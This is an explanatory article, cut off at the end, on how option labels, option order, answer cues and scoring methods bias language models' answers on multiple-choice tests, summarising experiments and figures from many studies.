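# How answer cues and option labels bias the multiple-choice answers of language models

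## How a model is asked a multiple-choice question and how its answer is read

In a multiple-choice test, the tester gives a language model a question and a short list of possible answers, then records which one the model picks. Researchers use such tests to measure knowledge and reasoning, and to survey the opinions models express. The format is popular because a program can mark it by comparing the pick with an answer key. Its weakness is that the pick depends partly on things that should not matter. A model may choose differently when the options are in a different order, when numbers replace the letters that label them, or when the prompt ends in "The correct option is:" instead of "Answer:".

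Most tests of the strongest models now use formats other than multiple choice. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists nine tests in its main index as of November 2026, and none uses multiple choice. Two of the tests the company runs outside the index still do. Multiple choice also remains common for testing models during training and for surveys of opinion.

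### Tokens, base models and chat models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes test scores, points out that a tester can therefore get an answer either by looking at the probabilities or by letting the model write.

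A model's vocabulary can contain several tokens for what a person would consider the same symbol. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, in which the letter D is token number 35 and the letter D with a space in front of it is token number 423. Each token has its own probability, so "the probability of D" is ambiguous unless the tester specifies which token is meant.

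Training on a very large body of text first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then usually train it further on conversations and instructions to produce an instruction-tuned or chat model, which still only continues a string of tokens. The chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, makes the string look like a conversation by adding special tokens that mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the reply begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that use different markers although both are built on Mistral 7B, and warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. If the marker that opens the reply is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

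The template matters because it comes between the question and the answer. If a prompt to a base model ends with "Answer:", the next token is the one the tester wants to read. With a chat model, template markers follow an "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, and the model then begins a new reply. To put the cue directly before the answer, the tester has to write it at the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. For models that reason in writing before they answer, prefilling the reply closes the reasoning block, so the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

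### One prompt and the choices in it

Here is a complete prompt for a base model, with an invented question:

```
Question: Which of these metals is liquid at 20 °C?
A. gallium
B. mercury
C. tin
D. zinc
Answer:
```

The correct answer is mercury. Gallium is a good distractor because it melts at just under 30 °C. The test item's content is the question and the four metals, and the tester chooses nearly everything else.

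| What the tester chooses | In this prompt | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Option labels | A, B, C, D, each with a full stop | a, 1, (A), a dash |
| Order of the options | gallium first | any of the 23 other orders |
| Answer cue | "Answer:", a partial cue | "The correct option is:", a full cue; no cue |
| Token to score | the letter with a space before it | the letter alone; the letter after a bracket |
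| Way of reading the answer | the most probable label | the written reply; the text of each option |

An option label is the symbol in front of an option. An answer cue is the wording immediately before the answer, which introduces it without favouring any option. A partial cue is a short fragment, while a full cue is a clause that only a label can complete.

Published tests differ on all of this. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that some developers write "A.", some write "(A)" and others put the letter between tags. Often the testing software determines the format. According to UK AISI's *Solvers*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing program Inspect, the program adds the letters itself, so users should leave them out of their data. It shuffles the options only if the user requests it.

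Testers also often put a few solved questions, usually five, before the real one to show the model what form the answer should take. The *OLMES* examples spread their correct answers across the labels, so that the model isn't shown, for example, four questions answered "A" and one answered "B" before the real one.

### Three ways of reading the answer

First-token scoring is the method that needs the least computation. It runs the model once on the prompt and takes whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the next token. It ignores every token that is not a label, even one that is more probable than any of the four. In a made-up example from Hugging Face, the model earns the point because the right letter is more probable than the other letters, although the model would actually have written "Zygote". One check for this problem is the valid-answer rate, the share of questions on which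 the most probable next token is one of the labels.

The second method lets the model write a reply and then extracts its choice from the text. Artificial Analysis asks for a last line of the form "Answer: A", which leaves room for reasoning above it. A program searches the reply for that pattern, tries eight looser patterns if it finds nothing, and takes the last match in case the model has corrected itself. The example prompt in Inspect Evals' *ARC*, a school science test, is stricter and asks for only the letter in a fixed format. Failed extraction can make a model look ignorant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, gives no points for a reply in the wrong format. Under that rule, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test on which blind guessing would earn 25%.

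The third method does without the list. The program puts each option after the question in turn, as if it were the answer, and computes how probable its text is:

log P(option) = log P(first token | question) + log P(second token | question, first token) + …

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Researchers call this cloze scoring. The prompt contains no labels or list of options, so neither can bias the result, and the order of the options "cannot matter", as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) puts it. The wording of an option can still affect its score a great deal. Each further token lowers the sum, so long options score lower than short ones unless the tester divides by length. An unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" scores lower than a plainer one even when it is right, because some of the probability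 goes to "bathtub" and other words for the same thing. Testers commonly correct for this by dividing the option's probability by the probability it has without the question. These corrections do not help with an option like "none of the above", which makes sense only next to the others.

These methods can give different scores and rankings for the same models. Hugging Face tested the same models with three programs for MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the letters, 63.7% when the model had to write the letter, and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of each letter followed by the full option text. Falcon 40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so LLaMA was clearly ahead on the first two programs but behind on the third. The prompts also differed slightly, which may explain some of the gap.

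Scores like these measure accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Calibration is how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%.

### From option texts to letters

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it scored the text of each option, a method called cloze scoring, and for a few years most others did the same. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2023) argued for having the model answer with a letter instead, because cloze scoring confuses the probability of a sentence with the probability that it is the right answer. A line from *Macbeth* may be the correct answer to a question about Shakespeare and still be improbable English. With a lettered list, the prompt contains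 all the options and the model has to produce only one token, so the tester runs the model once per question instead of once per option.

Lettered prompts gave Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, higher accuracy than cloze scoring on 16 of 20 datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Codex rose from 65.6% with the best variant of cloze scoring to 83.0% with letters, but the original GPT-3 fell from 57.4% to 41.4%. Robinson and his co-authors attributed the difference to the models' ability to connect a label with the option it marks, which they called symbol binding. They measured it by asking each of 100 questions with its four options in all 24 possible orders and counting how often the model gave its most frequent answer. Codex was far more consistent than GPT-3, and several weaker models scored close to 25%, the baseline for four options.

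Later work fits this account. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that listing the options increased the probability assigned to them but made some base models less accurate. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training. Its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, and then overtook its cloze score. For a strong model, the cloze score is the misleading one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with lettered options and 69.0% with the cloze format.

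So cloze scoring is now used mainly for small or partly trained models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, looked for the test set-ups whose scores are most useful during training, meaning that they rise steadily, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Among models with 2 billion parameters, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons and letter scoring won 20%. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%, but the researchers consider this result only suggestive because they tested just three such models.

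Mai and Liang (2024) explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the Stanford test suite HELM switched from token probabilities to the letter the model writes because several companies, including Anthropic, did not supply their commercial models' token probabilities to outside users. Claude 3 then replied in whole sentences until the testers added "Answer with only a single letter" to the prompt.

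### How a small preference changes an answer

When options are listed with letters, a model can keep choosing the same letter after the options are reordered, a problem that cloze scoring cannot have. Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the most probable label was A, for pizza. When they reversed the list, the most probable label was still A, which now stood for French beans.

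GPT-3 may have had a label preference, a tendency to choose the letter A whatever it marks, or a position preference, a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. This example doesn't show which, because A was the first label both times. Telling them apart requires experiments that change the letters and positions independently. Both are forms of option bias, which many papers call selection bias.

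Even a weak preference of this kind can change an answer. In the question about metals, suppose that a model without any option bias would give mercury 40% and gallium 36%. Suppose also that a slight label preference multiplies the weight of the token A by 1.2 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%.

| | Gallium | Mercury | Tin | Zinc | All other tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
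| No preference | 36.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | mercury |
| Preference for A, gallium at A | 40.3% | 37.3% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 14.0% | gallium |
| Preference for A, mercury at A | 33.3% | 44.4% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 13.9% | mercury |

With gallium at A, the model answers incorrectly. If mercury and gallium swap places, it answers correctly, and by a wider margin than it would have without the preference. Its knowledge of metals is the same in both rows.

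A preference of this size changes the answer only when the leading option is less than 1.2 times as probable as the option at A. If mercury had been at 80% and gallium at 3%, the model would have answered mercury in any order. The preference therefore affects only close questions. It makes the model miss some questions whose right answer is at B, C or D, and get some right by luck when the right answer is at A. If these effects roughly cancel, the model's accuracy will look stable even though many of its individual answers depend on the order of the options.

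## Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list

As the GPT-3 pizza example showed, reordering an ordinary lettered list cannot separate a label preference from a position preference. The texts move but the letters stay in place, so the top option is always A. Even running the question in every possible order would not separate the two preferences.

A tester needs to know whether a model prefers a letter or a position, because changing the labels may remove a preference for the letter A but does not affect a preference for the first option.

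### Changing the letter and the place separately

To separate the two, the tester has to print lists that look slightly odd. Here are four layouts of the question about metals.

| Layout | The list as printed | Gallium's letter | Gallium's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. gallium, B. mercury, C. tin, D. zinc | A | first |
| Only the labels reversed | D. gallium, C. mercury, B. tin, A. zinc | D | first |
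| Options reversed, each with its label | D. zinc, C. tin, B. mercury, A. gallium | A | last |
| Only the texts reversed | A. zinc, B. tin, C. mercury, D. gallium | D | last |

Suppose a model answers "gallium" in the original layout only because gallium is labeled A. If the tester reverses only the labels, the model switches to zinc, which is now labeled A. If each option moves with its label, the model stays with gallium, now at the bottom of the list. A model that picks the first option keeps gallium when only the labels change and switches to zinc when the options move with their labels. Both models switch to zinc in the last layout, which is the usual way of reordering a test.

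*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tests current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the layout in which each label moves with its option. The models get each question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders.

A tester can also remove the labels and have the model answer with the text of an option. With no letters to prefer, any option bias that remains should come from the option's place in the list.

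### Moving the answers, shuffling the labels and removing them

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. They used MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge.

The first experiment was an answer-moving test, which put the correct answer to every MMLU question at the same letter. Each model answered the full set of questions four times, once for each letter. A model without option bias would get about the same score every time.

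| Accuracy on MMLU | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo on the original test but above it when every correct answer was at A. This gain isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that always answered A would have scored 100%.

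The answer-moving test shows that a model has an option bias but not whether it prefers a letter or a place, because A is always first. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels, printing them in random orders such as B, D, A, C while leaving the options in place. Each letter now appeared in every place, so a preference for a place could no longer make one letter look better than another. To measure the remaining bias, they calculated the model's accuracy when the correct answer was at A, at B and so on, and took the standard deviation of these percentages. The standard deviation is zero if a model does equally well at every letter.

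For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the spread hardly changed, going from 5.5 to 5.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell by three to four points, which the researchers attributed to the less natural prompt. When they removed the labels instead, the spread dropped to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge. They concluded that label preference was a main cause of option bias, while position preference was "somewhat present but quite irregular".

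The table gives the spread with labels and then without them, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for the two models that fit this conclusion worst.

| Spread in points, with → without labels | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 1.0 | 3.3 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 → 9.6 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 5.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 7.3 → 4.9 |
| Average change, 20 models | −6.4 | −5.1 | −6.2 |

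On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the bias of these two Llama 2 models rose when the labels were removed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label preference and position preference had been offsetting each other. If a model favours the letter A and also favours options near the end of the list, the two preferences partly cancel in an ordinary prompt, and removing the letters leaves only the position preference. So a small bias in the standard format doesn't prove that a model has neither preference.

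The removal experiment is weaker evidence because it changes the scoring as well as the labels. The open models were scored on the option texts, adjusted for length, instead of on the first token, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option instead of a letter. This change may explain part of the drop in bias. The conclusion is more credible because the shuffling experiment supports it without changing the scoring. Removing the labels was also an unattractive remedy because average accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points depending on the test, although it rose by 1 to 4 points when the prompt contained five solved examples.

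### Reversing the labels or the order

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, used the layouts in the first table above. They gave six chat models each question in the original layout and in one of the changed ones, and measured the flip rate, which is how often the chosen option differed between the two. The results below are for MMLU and for Winogrande, which has two options per question.

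| Flip rate | MMLU, labels reversed | MMLU, options reversed with labels | Winogrande, labels reversed | Winogrande, options reversed with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 16% | 26% | 24% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 19% | 32% | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24% | 31% | 22% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 66% | 4% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39% | 39% | 89% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55% | 50% | 96% | 20% |

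The Llama 2 results on Winogrande show both preferences clearly. The 7B model nearly always chose the option in the same position, whatever its letter, while the 13B model nearly always chose the same letter, even when it moved to a different position. All three Llama 2 models scored below 50% on this test, which is no better than guessing, and their guesses depended on how the options were laid out.

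For the three commercial models, order mattered more than labels in 17 of 18 comparisons across six tests. Zheng and colleagues found mostly label preference in another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they measured the spread in accuracy between letters, which grows only if a model leans the same way on many questions. The 18 comparisons used the flip rate, which counts every changed answer, including those that move up the list on one question and down on the next. A new order can therefore change many answers even if the model doesn't consistently prefer one place, which fits the "irregular" position preference that Zheng and colleagues described.

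### Why a model might favour a particular letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found a substantial preference for A in all of them, strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. A was always the first option in this experiment, so they ran a second one on base models from five families, randomizing both the order of the options and their letters 3,000 times per question. On most questions, the models showed both a letter preference and a position preference. Letter preference was more common, and position preference declined more as models grew.

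Researchers suspected that models favour the label A because the word "A" so often begins an English sentence, as in "A man walked in". To test this, they replaced the label B with I, a word that begins sentences even more often. Small models then favoured I over A. The result supports the idea but doesn't prove it, since I is also the Roman numeral for one and models might favour it for that reason.

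Replacing the usual labels with letters of similar frequency in English, such as R, S, N and L, made label preference somewhat less common but increased position preference substantially. A tester who changes the labels to remove label preference should therefore check that position preference has not grown.

Letter frequency can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat models on ARC-Challenge, where A was correct for 23% of questions. The 7B model chose A 57% of the time and never chose D. The 13B model chose A 1% of the time, and the 70B model favoured C. Zheng and colleagues also found no consistent preference among models of one family, which learn from the same text. They guess that the favoured letter depends on the training data, the order in which a model meets it and the model's size.

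The same model can favour different letters in different prompts. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked the 7B chat version of Llama 2 whether snippets of film reviews were negative or positive. The options were "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and the researchers prefilled the reply with "I believe the best answer is: (". The model classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly, but 15% of the negative ones.

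Papadatos and Freedman first thought that the model might prefer positive words, but when they swapped the two words, it leaned towards "(B) Negative". To test whether it preferred the last option, they printed B above A. The model still favoured B, though less confidently. Having ruled out the word and the place, they relabelled the options "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", and the model classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones correctly. The new labels are also the initials of the answers, which may have helped. The same model mostly chose A on the science questions of Wei and colleagues, so a tester can't assume that a model's favourite letter on one prompt will be its favourite on another.

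Training after the base model stage can also create a label preference. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for each correct answer. They trained one version of each model on two-option questions and another on ten-option questions, then tested both versions on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly from A to J. The versions trained on two options chose A and B far too often, while those trained on ten spread their answers almost evenly, and more evenly than the original models did.

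A likely reason is that only A and B could earn a reward during the two-option training. Guo and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their models may have learned to favour the first two places rather than the letters. Either way, a developer who trains on true-or-false or other two-option questions could introduce a bias that shows up only on longer lists.

### When the model is unsure between two options

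In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) proposed an explanation for why some answers flip and others don't: the model must be unsure between its top two or three options, and their places in the list must then tip the choice. The worked example with mercury and gallium follows this mechanism.

The study measured how much option order could change the accuracy of GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT by using the answer key to pick the best or worst order for each question. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 84.3%, but it could fall to 71.7% or rise to 94.6%. On abstract algebra, its accuracy was 57% and could fall to 27% or rise to 80%. A random order would almost never produce scores this extreme.

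Their evidence for the uncertainty half of the proposal is indirect, because they had no access to the models' probabilities:

- The gap between best and worst order was larger on tests where the models made more errors.
- More than 60% of the questions that flipped for GPT-4 also flipped for InstructGPT, and many had two options with similar meanings. One asked what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive".
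- When the researchers asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models said yes for over 94% of the questions that flipped. This would be stronger evidence alongside the figure for questions that did not flip.

They also had the models rank the options, then kept only the top two. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 84.2%, almost the same as with all five options, so the weaker options had little effect. Order had the most influence when the top two options were at opposite ends of the list and the least when they were next to each other.

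Zheng and colleagues objected that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka never varied the labels separately from their positions, so what they call positional bias could be a preference for letters. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the claim about uncertainty, which Zheng's own results support. When Zheng and colleagues corrected for label preference, the answers that changed were mostly ones the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually among its original top two. Wei and colleagues found higher flip rates on the harder MMLU subjects for the four strongest of their six models. In newer work that *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises, Tamba tested four commercial models on every possible order of the options and could detect position bias only where their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models answered correctly in almost any order.

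The film reviews show that the explanation has limits. Llama 2 got most of the negative snippets wrong with the labels A and B, although its 96% with P and N suggests that it could recognise them. A strong enough label preference can override an answer the model could otherwise give.

### What current models do

Nearly all the experiments that separate letters from places used models from 2023 or earlier, and their results no longer describe the strongest models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. When GPT-5.2 answered MMLU questions directly, the best and worst letters were 3.6 points apart. The gap for Llama 30B in 2023 was 27 points.

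Larger models don't always have a smaller gap. The gap was 15.3 points for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 12.1 for the 235-billion-parameter model. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap from 12.1 to 2.7 points for the largest Qwen3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no bias when it reasoned at length before answering.

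Li and colleagues' results suggest that testers should be wary of relying on a model's good record in English. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's gap rose from 2.9 points in English to 29.5 in Arabic. Solved examples in the prompt could also widen the gap, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.2's direct answers, where it rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

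The order of the options hardly matters on tests that a model has nearly mastered. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test right with the options in their original order and 98.7% after shuffling. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers. The study attributes these changes to chance rather than position because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. But this balance doesn't rule out an effect of position, because a model with a strong preference for A will also gain about as many questions as it loses if the correct answers are spread over the letters before and after the shuffle.

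Biases are easier to find where no option is clearly right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models on crisis scenarios and reshuffled the options for each run. On two-option questions about arms control, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. On two-option questions about acquiring nuclear weapons, all three models' rates were within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tests models on geography, reports a strong position bias in the recent GPT-6 Luna, although the model's accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher with the original option order than with shuffled orders.

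None of these tests of current models separates the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place in the list, but *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to users, checks the two separately. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. The order of the options had some effect, mostly in GPT-5 mini, and its direction depended on the form of the question. GPT-5 mini leaned towards the option listed first by 15.8 percentage points when it had to restate its verdict in an open reply, and towards the one listed last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

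## Choosing option labels: capitals, small letters, numbers and dashes

A good label is easy for the model to connect with its option and for the marking program to recognise, and it has no meaning of its own. No set of labels is best in all three respects.

| Labels | In favour | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | the usual choice, so scores are comparable with published ones | many models prefer one of the letters |
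| a, b, c, d | the same familiar order | "a" is also a word, and "(a)" makes some models fail |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | readable in any script | confusing when the options are numbers; two tokens long in some models |
| I, II, III, IV | distinct from numeric options | hard for some models to use |
| А, Б, В, Г (Cyrillic) | match the language of the test | the third label looks like a Latin B |
| a dash for every option | no letter to prefer | the model has to write out its answer |

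### Four label sets on the same questions

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) compared capitals, small letters, numbers and Roman numerals as option labels on questions about images. They ran seven open models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters on five tests. Each label set appeared in 12 formats, combining four kinds of punctuation around the label with three ways of separating the options. To cancel out the models' preference for certain positions, they asked each question once for every rotation of its options.

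The table gives each model's average over the 12 formats on A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about pictures.

| Accuracy on A-OKVQA | Capitals | Small letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 78.1% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.4% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 90.6% | 72.6% | 90.0% | 71.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
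| Phi-4 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 74.6% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.6% | 87.5% | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Switching from capitals to small letters changed Gemma 3's average by 0.2 points here and by 0.2 or 0.3 points on three of the other tests. The fifth test, MME-RealWorld-Lite, has five options per question instead of at most four. On that test, Gemma 3's score fell from 36.0% with capitals to 32.6% with small letters, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 47.0% to 45.0%. Nearly all their replies were valid labels, so the models were choosing different options, but the cause is unclear.

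The study's results table has two rows for each label set, and the difference between them is easy to mistake for an effect of case. In the rows marked with a dagger, the model first answered the question without seeing any options, and the researchers then put that answer into the multiple-choice prompt. With capital labels, this raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 45.8% to 48.6% on HRBench-4K and from 34.6% to 41.0% on V\*Bench, two tests that use high-resolution images. Changing case shifted accuracy by only 0.2 points on each test. Adding the earlier answer lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on V\*Bench from 79.9% to 73.9%.

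### Why small letters failed in some models

Most of the large losses with small letters come from one format, "(a)". When commas separated the options, LLaVA-OneVision scored 3.8% with "(a)" but about 90% with "a.", "a:", "a)" and "(A)".

The model could still answer the questions. With "(a)", only 4.4% of its answers were valid, but about 87% of those were correct. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted only an exact label and limited the model's output to the number of tokens a label needs, so a reply that began with a bracket counted as wrong. They trace the problem to vocabularies in which "(a" is a single token, so the token "a" never appears in the prompt.

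Excluding the "(a)" and "(A)" formats, LLaVA-OneVision averaged 90.6% with capitals and 90.4% with small letters, and Qwen2-VL did slightly better with small letters. But even without those formats, LLaVA-1.5 scored about 79% with capitals and 70–76% with small letters when each option was on its own line.

The failure of "(a)" also affects the study's overall estimate that capitals add 6 points over small letters. The statistical model estimates one effect for the labels and another for the punctuation, but none for particular combinations, so some of that failure counts against small letters in general.

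A tester can run into this failure by accident, because "(a)" is the standard format of A-OKVQA. LLaVA-OneVision ranked sixth of the seven models in that format, but first with "A." and commas between the options.

### Numbers, Roman numerals and words

Numbers did about as well as capitals for most models on A-OKVQA. Qwen2-VL's apparent gain of 3 points with numbers comes from its trouble with "(A)". On V\*Bench, however, Qwen2.5-VL scored 75.5% with numbers and 79.9% with capitals. LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 use two tokens to write a number, which matters for first-token scoring.

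Apart from "(a)", Roman numerals were the riskiest of the four sets. LLaVA-OneVision lost almost 19 points with them on A-OKVQA. Over 99% of its replies were valid, but it chose the wrong options, and Rosenthal and colleagues found that it had a strong bias toward some numerals over others. Phi-4, by contrast, lost points because many of its replies were not valid labels.

Models might do best with the labels that appeared most often in their training data. To test this, the researchers gave Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL three unusual sets of labels: the names of Greek letters, compass directions, and nouns such as "key" and "desk". Every label was a single token for both models.

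| Accuracy on V\*Bench | Capitals | Numbers | Greek letter names | Directions | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 70.9% | 49.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.9% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 65.3% | 60.8% |

"Alpha" and "beta" worked almost as well as ordinary labels, although they rarely mark the options of a test, so familiarity can't fully explain why some labels work better than others. The label sets that failed were made of everyday words, whose meanings may have interfered with the choice. These words also lack the fixed order of letters and numbers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

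The researchers also examined Qwen2.5-VL's attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Four heads consistently focused on the labels when the model was about to answer. On V\*Bench, these heads singled out one label more clearly when the labels were letters than when they were numbers, and least clearly when they were Roman numerals. Accuracy followed the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that some labels are easier for the model to pick out and copy, but the correlation is based on only five label sets in one model.

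### Latin, Cyrillic and numeric labels in recent models

Newer models seem less sensitive to option labels. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested three models on 400 Ukrainian-language questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, changing only the labels.

| Accuracy with the question shown | Latin capitals | Cyrillic capitals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
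| GPT-5.6 | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Nova Pro | 57.8% | 58.3% | 57.0% |

The largest change was a gain of 2.7 percentage points, or 11 more correct answers on 400 questions, when Sonnet 4.6 went from Latin letters to numbers. Switching between Latin and Cyrillic letters changed no score by more than 1.8 points, even when Ovcharov hid the question and showed only the options.

No model answered with a Latin letter when the labels were Cyrillic. A marking program still has to distinguish the two alphabets, because the Cyrillic В, which marks the third option, looks the same as the Latin B, which marks the second.

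Changing the option labels, like changing the order of the options, can change a model's answers even when its accuracy stays stable. When the question was hidden, Sonnet 4.6 had little information on which to base its answers, and its preferences became visible.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, question hidden | Latin capitals | Cyrillic capitals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.3% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
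| Chose the first option | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Chose the last option | 41.5% | 47.7% | 31.0% |

Replacing Cyrillic letters with numbers cut the share of questions answered with the last option by almost 17 percentage points, or 67 of the 400 questions, while accuracy changed by little more than one point. Switching from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy. In an opinion survey, where no option is correct, the same shift would change the result.

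Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option under all three label sets, which suggests a position preference. How strongly it favored the last option depended partly on the label. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these questions comes mainly from an option's position and less from its label.

For other recent models, there is only an upper limit on the effect of labels. Rosenthal and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-mini on V\*Bench in all 48 formats, which varied labels, punctuation and separators. Its accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, so labels alone changed it by at most about 4 points.

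### Giving every option the same label

A tester can avoid letter preference by putting the same symbol in front of every option. The model then has to answer with the option's text, because the symbol doesn't distinguish one option from another.

In *ABCD* (2026), Nowak, Cadet and Chin compared three conditions in which every option had the same label (a dash, an emoji or an X) with three in which each option had a different one (letters, numbers or different emoji). The model wrote out its answer in all six conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. When the researchers moved the correct answer to different positions, accuracy varied less with identical labels than with distinct ones.

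They warn against X, however, because people use it to mark wrong answers and to stand for unknowns. A model may have learned these associations, which would make X less neutral than a dash, the usual mark for an item in an unordered list. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, but the idea fits the poor results of nouns and directions as labels.

Nowak and colleagues also compared letters with dashes on questions and options made up of random words, where a model could beat the 25% expected from guessing only by exploiting a pattern. In the five solved examples, the correct answer was always in the same position as in the test question. When models wrote out their answers, six of 13 averaged about 25% with lettered options, and eight did with dashes. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above 25% with dashes, since models can still use an option's position in the list when the letters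 are gone.

### Capitals in the text of an option

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) studied capitals in the text rather than in the option labels, so their results are little help in choosing between "A" and "a" as a label. They call the correct answer, taken from the answer key, the "target" and the rest of the input the "context".

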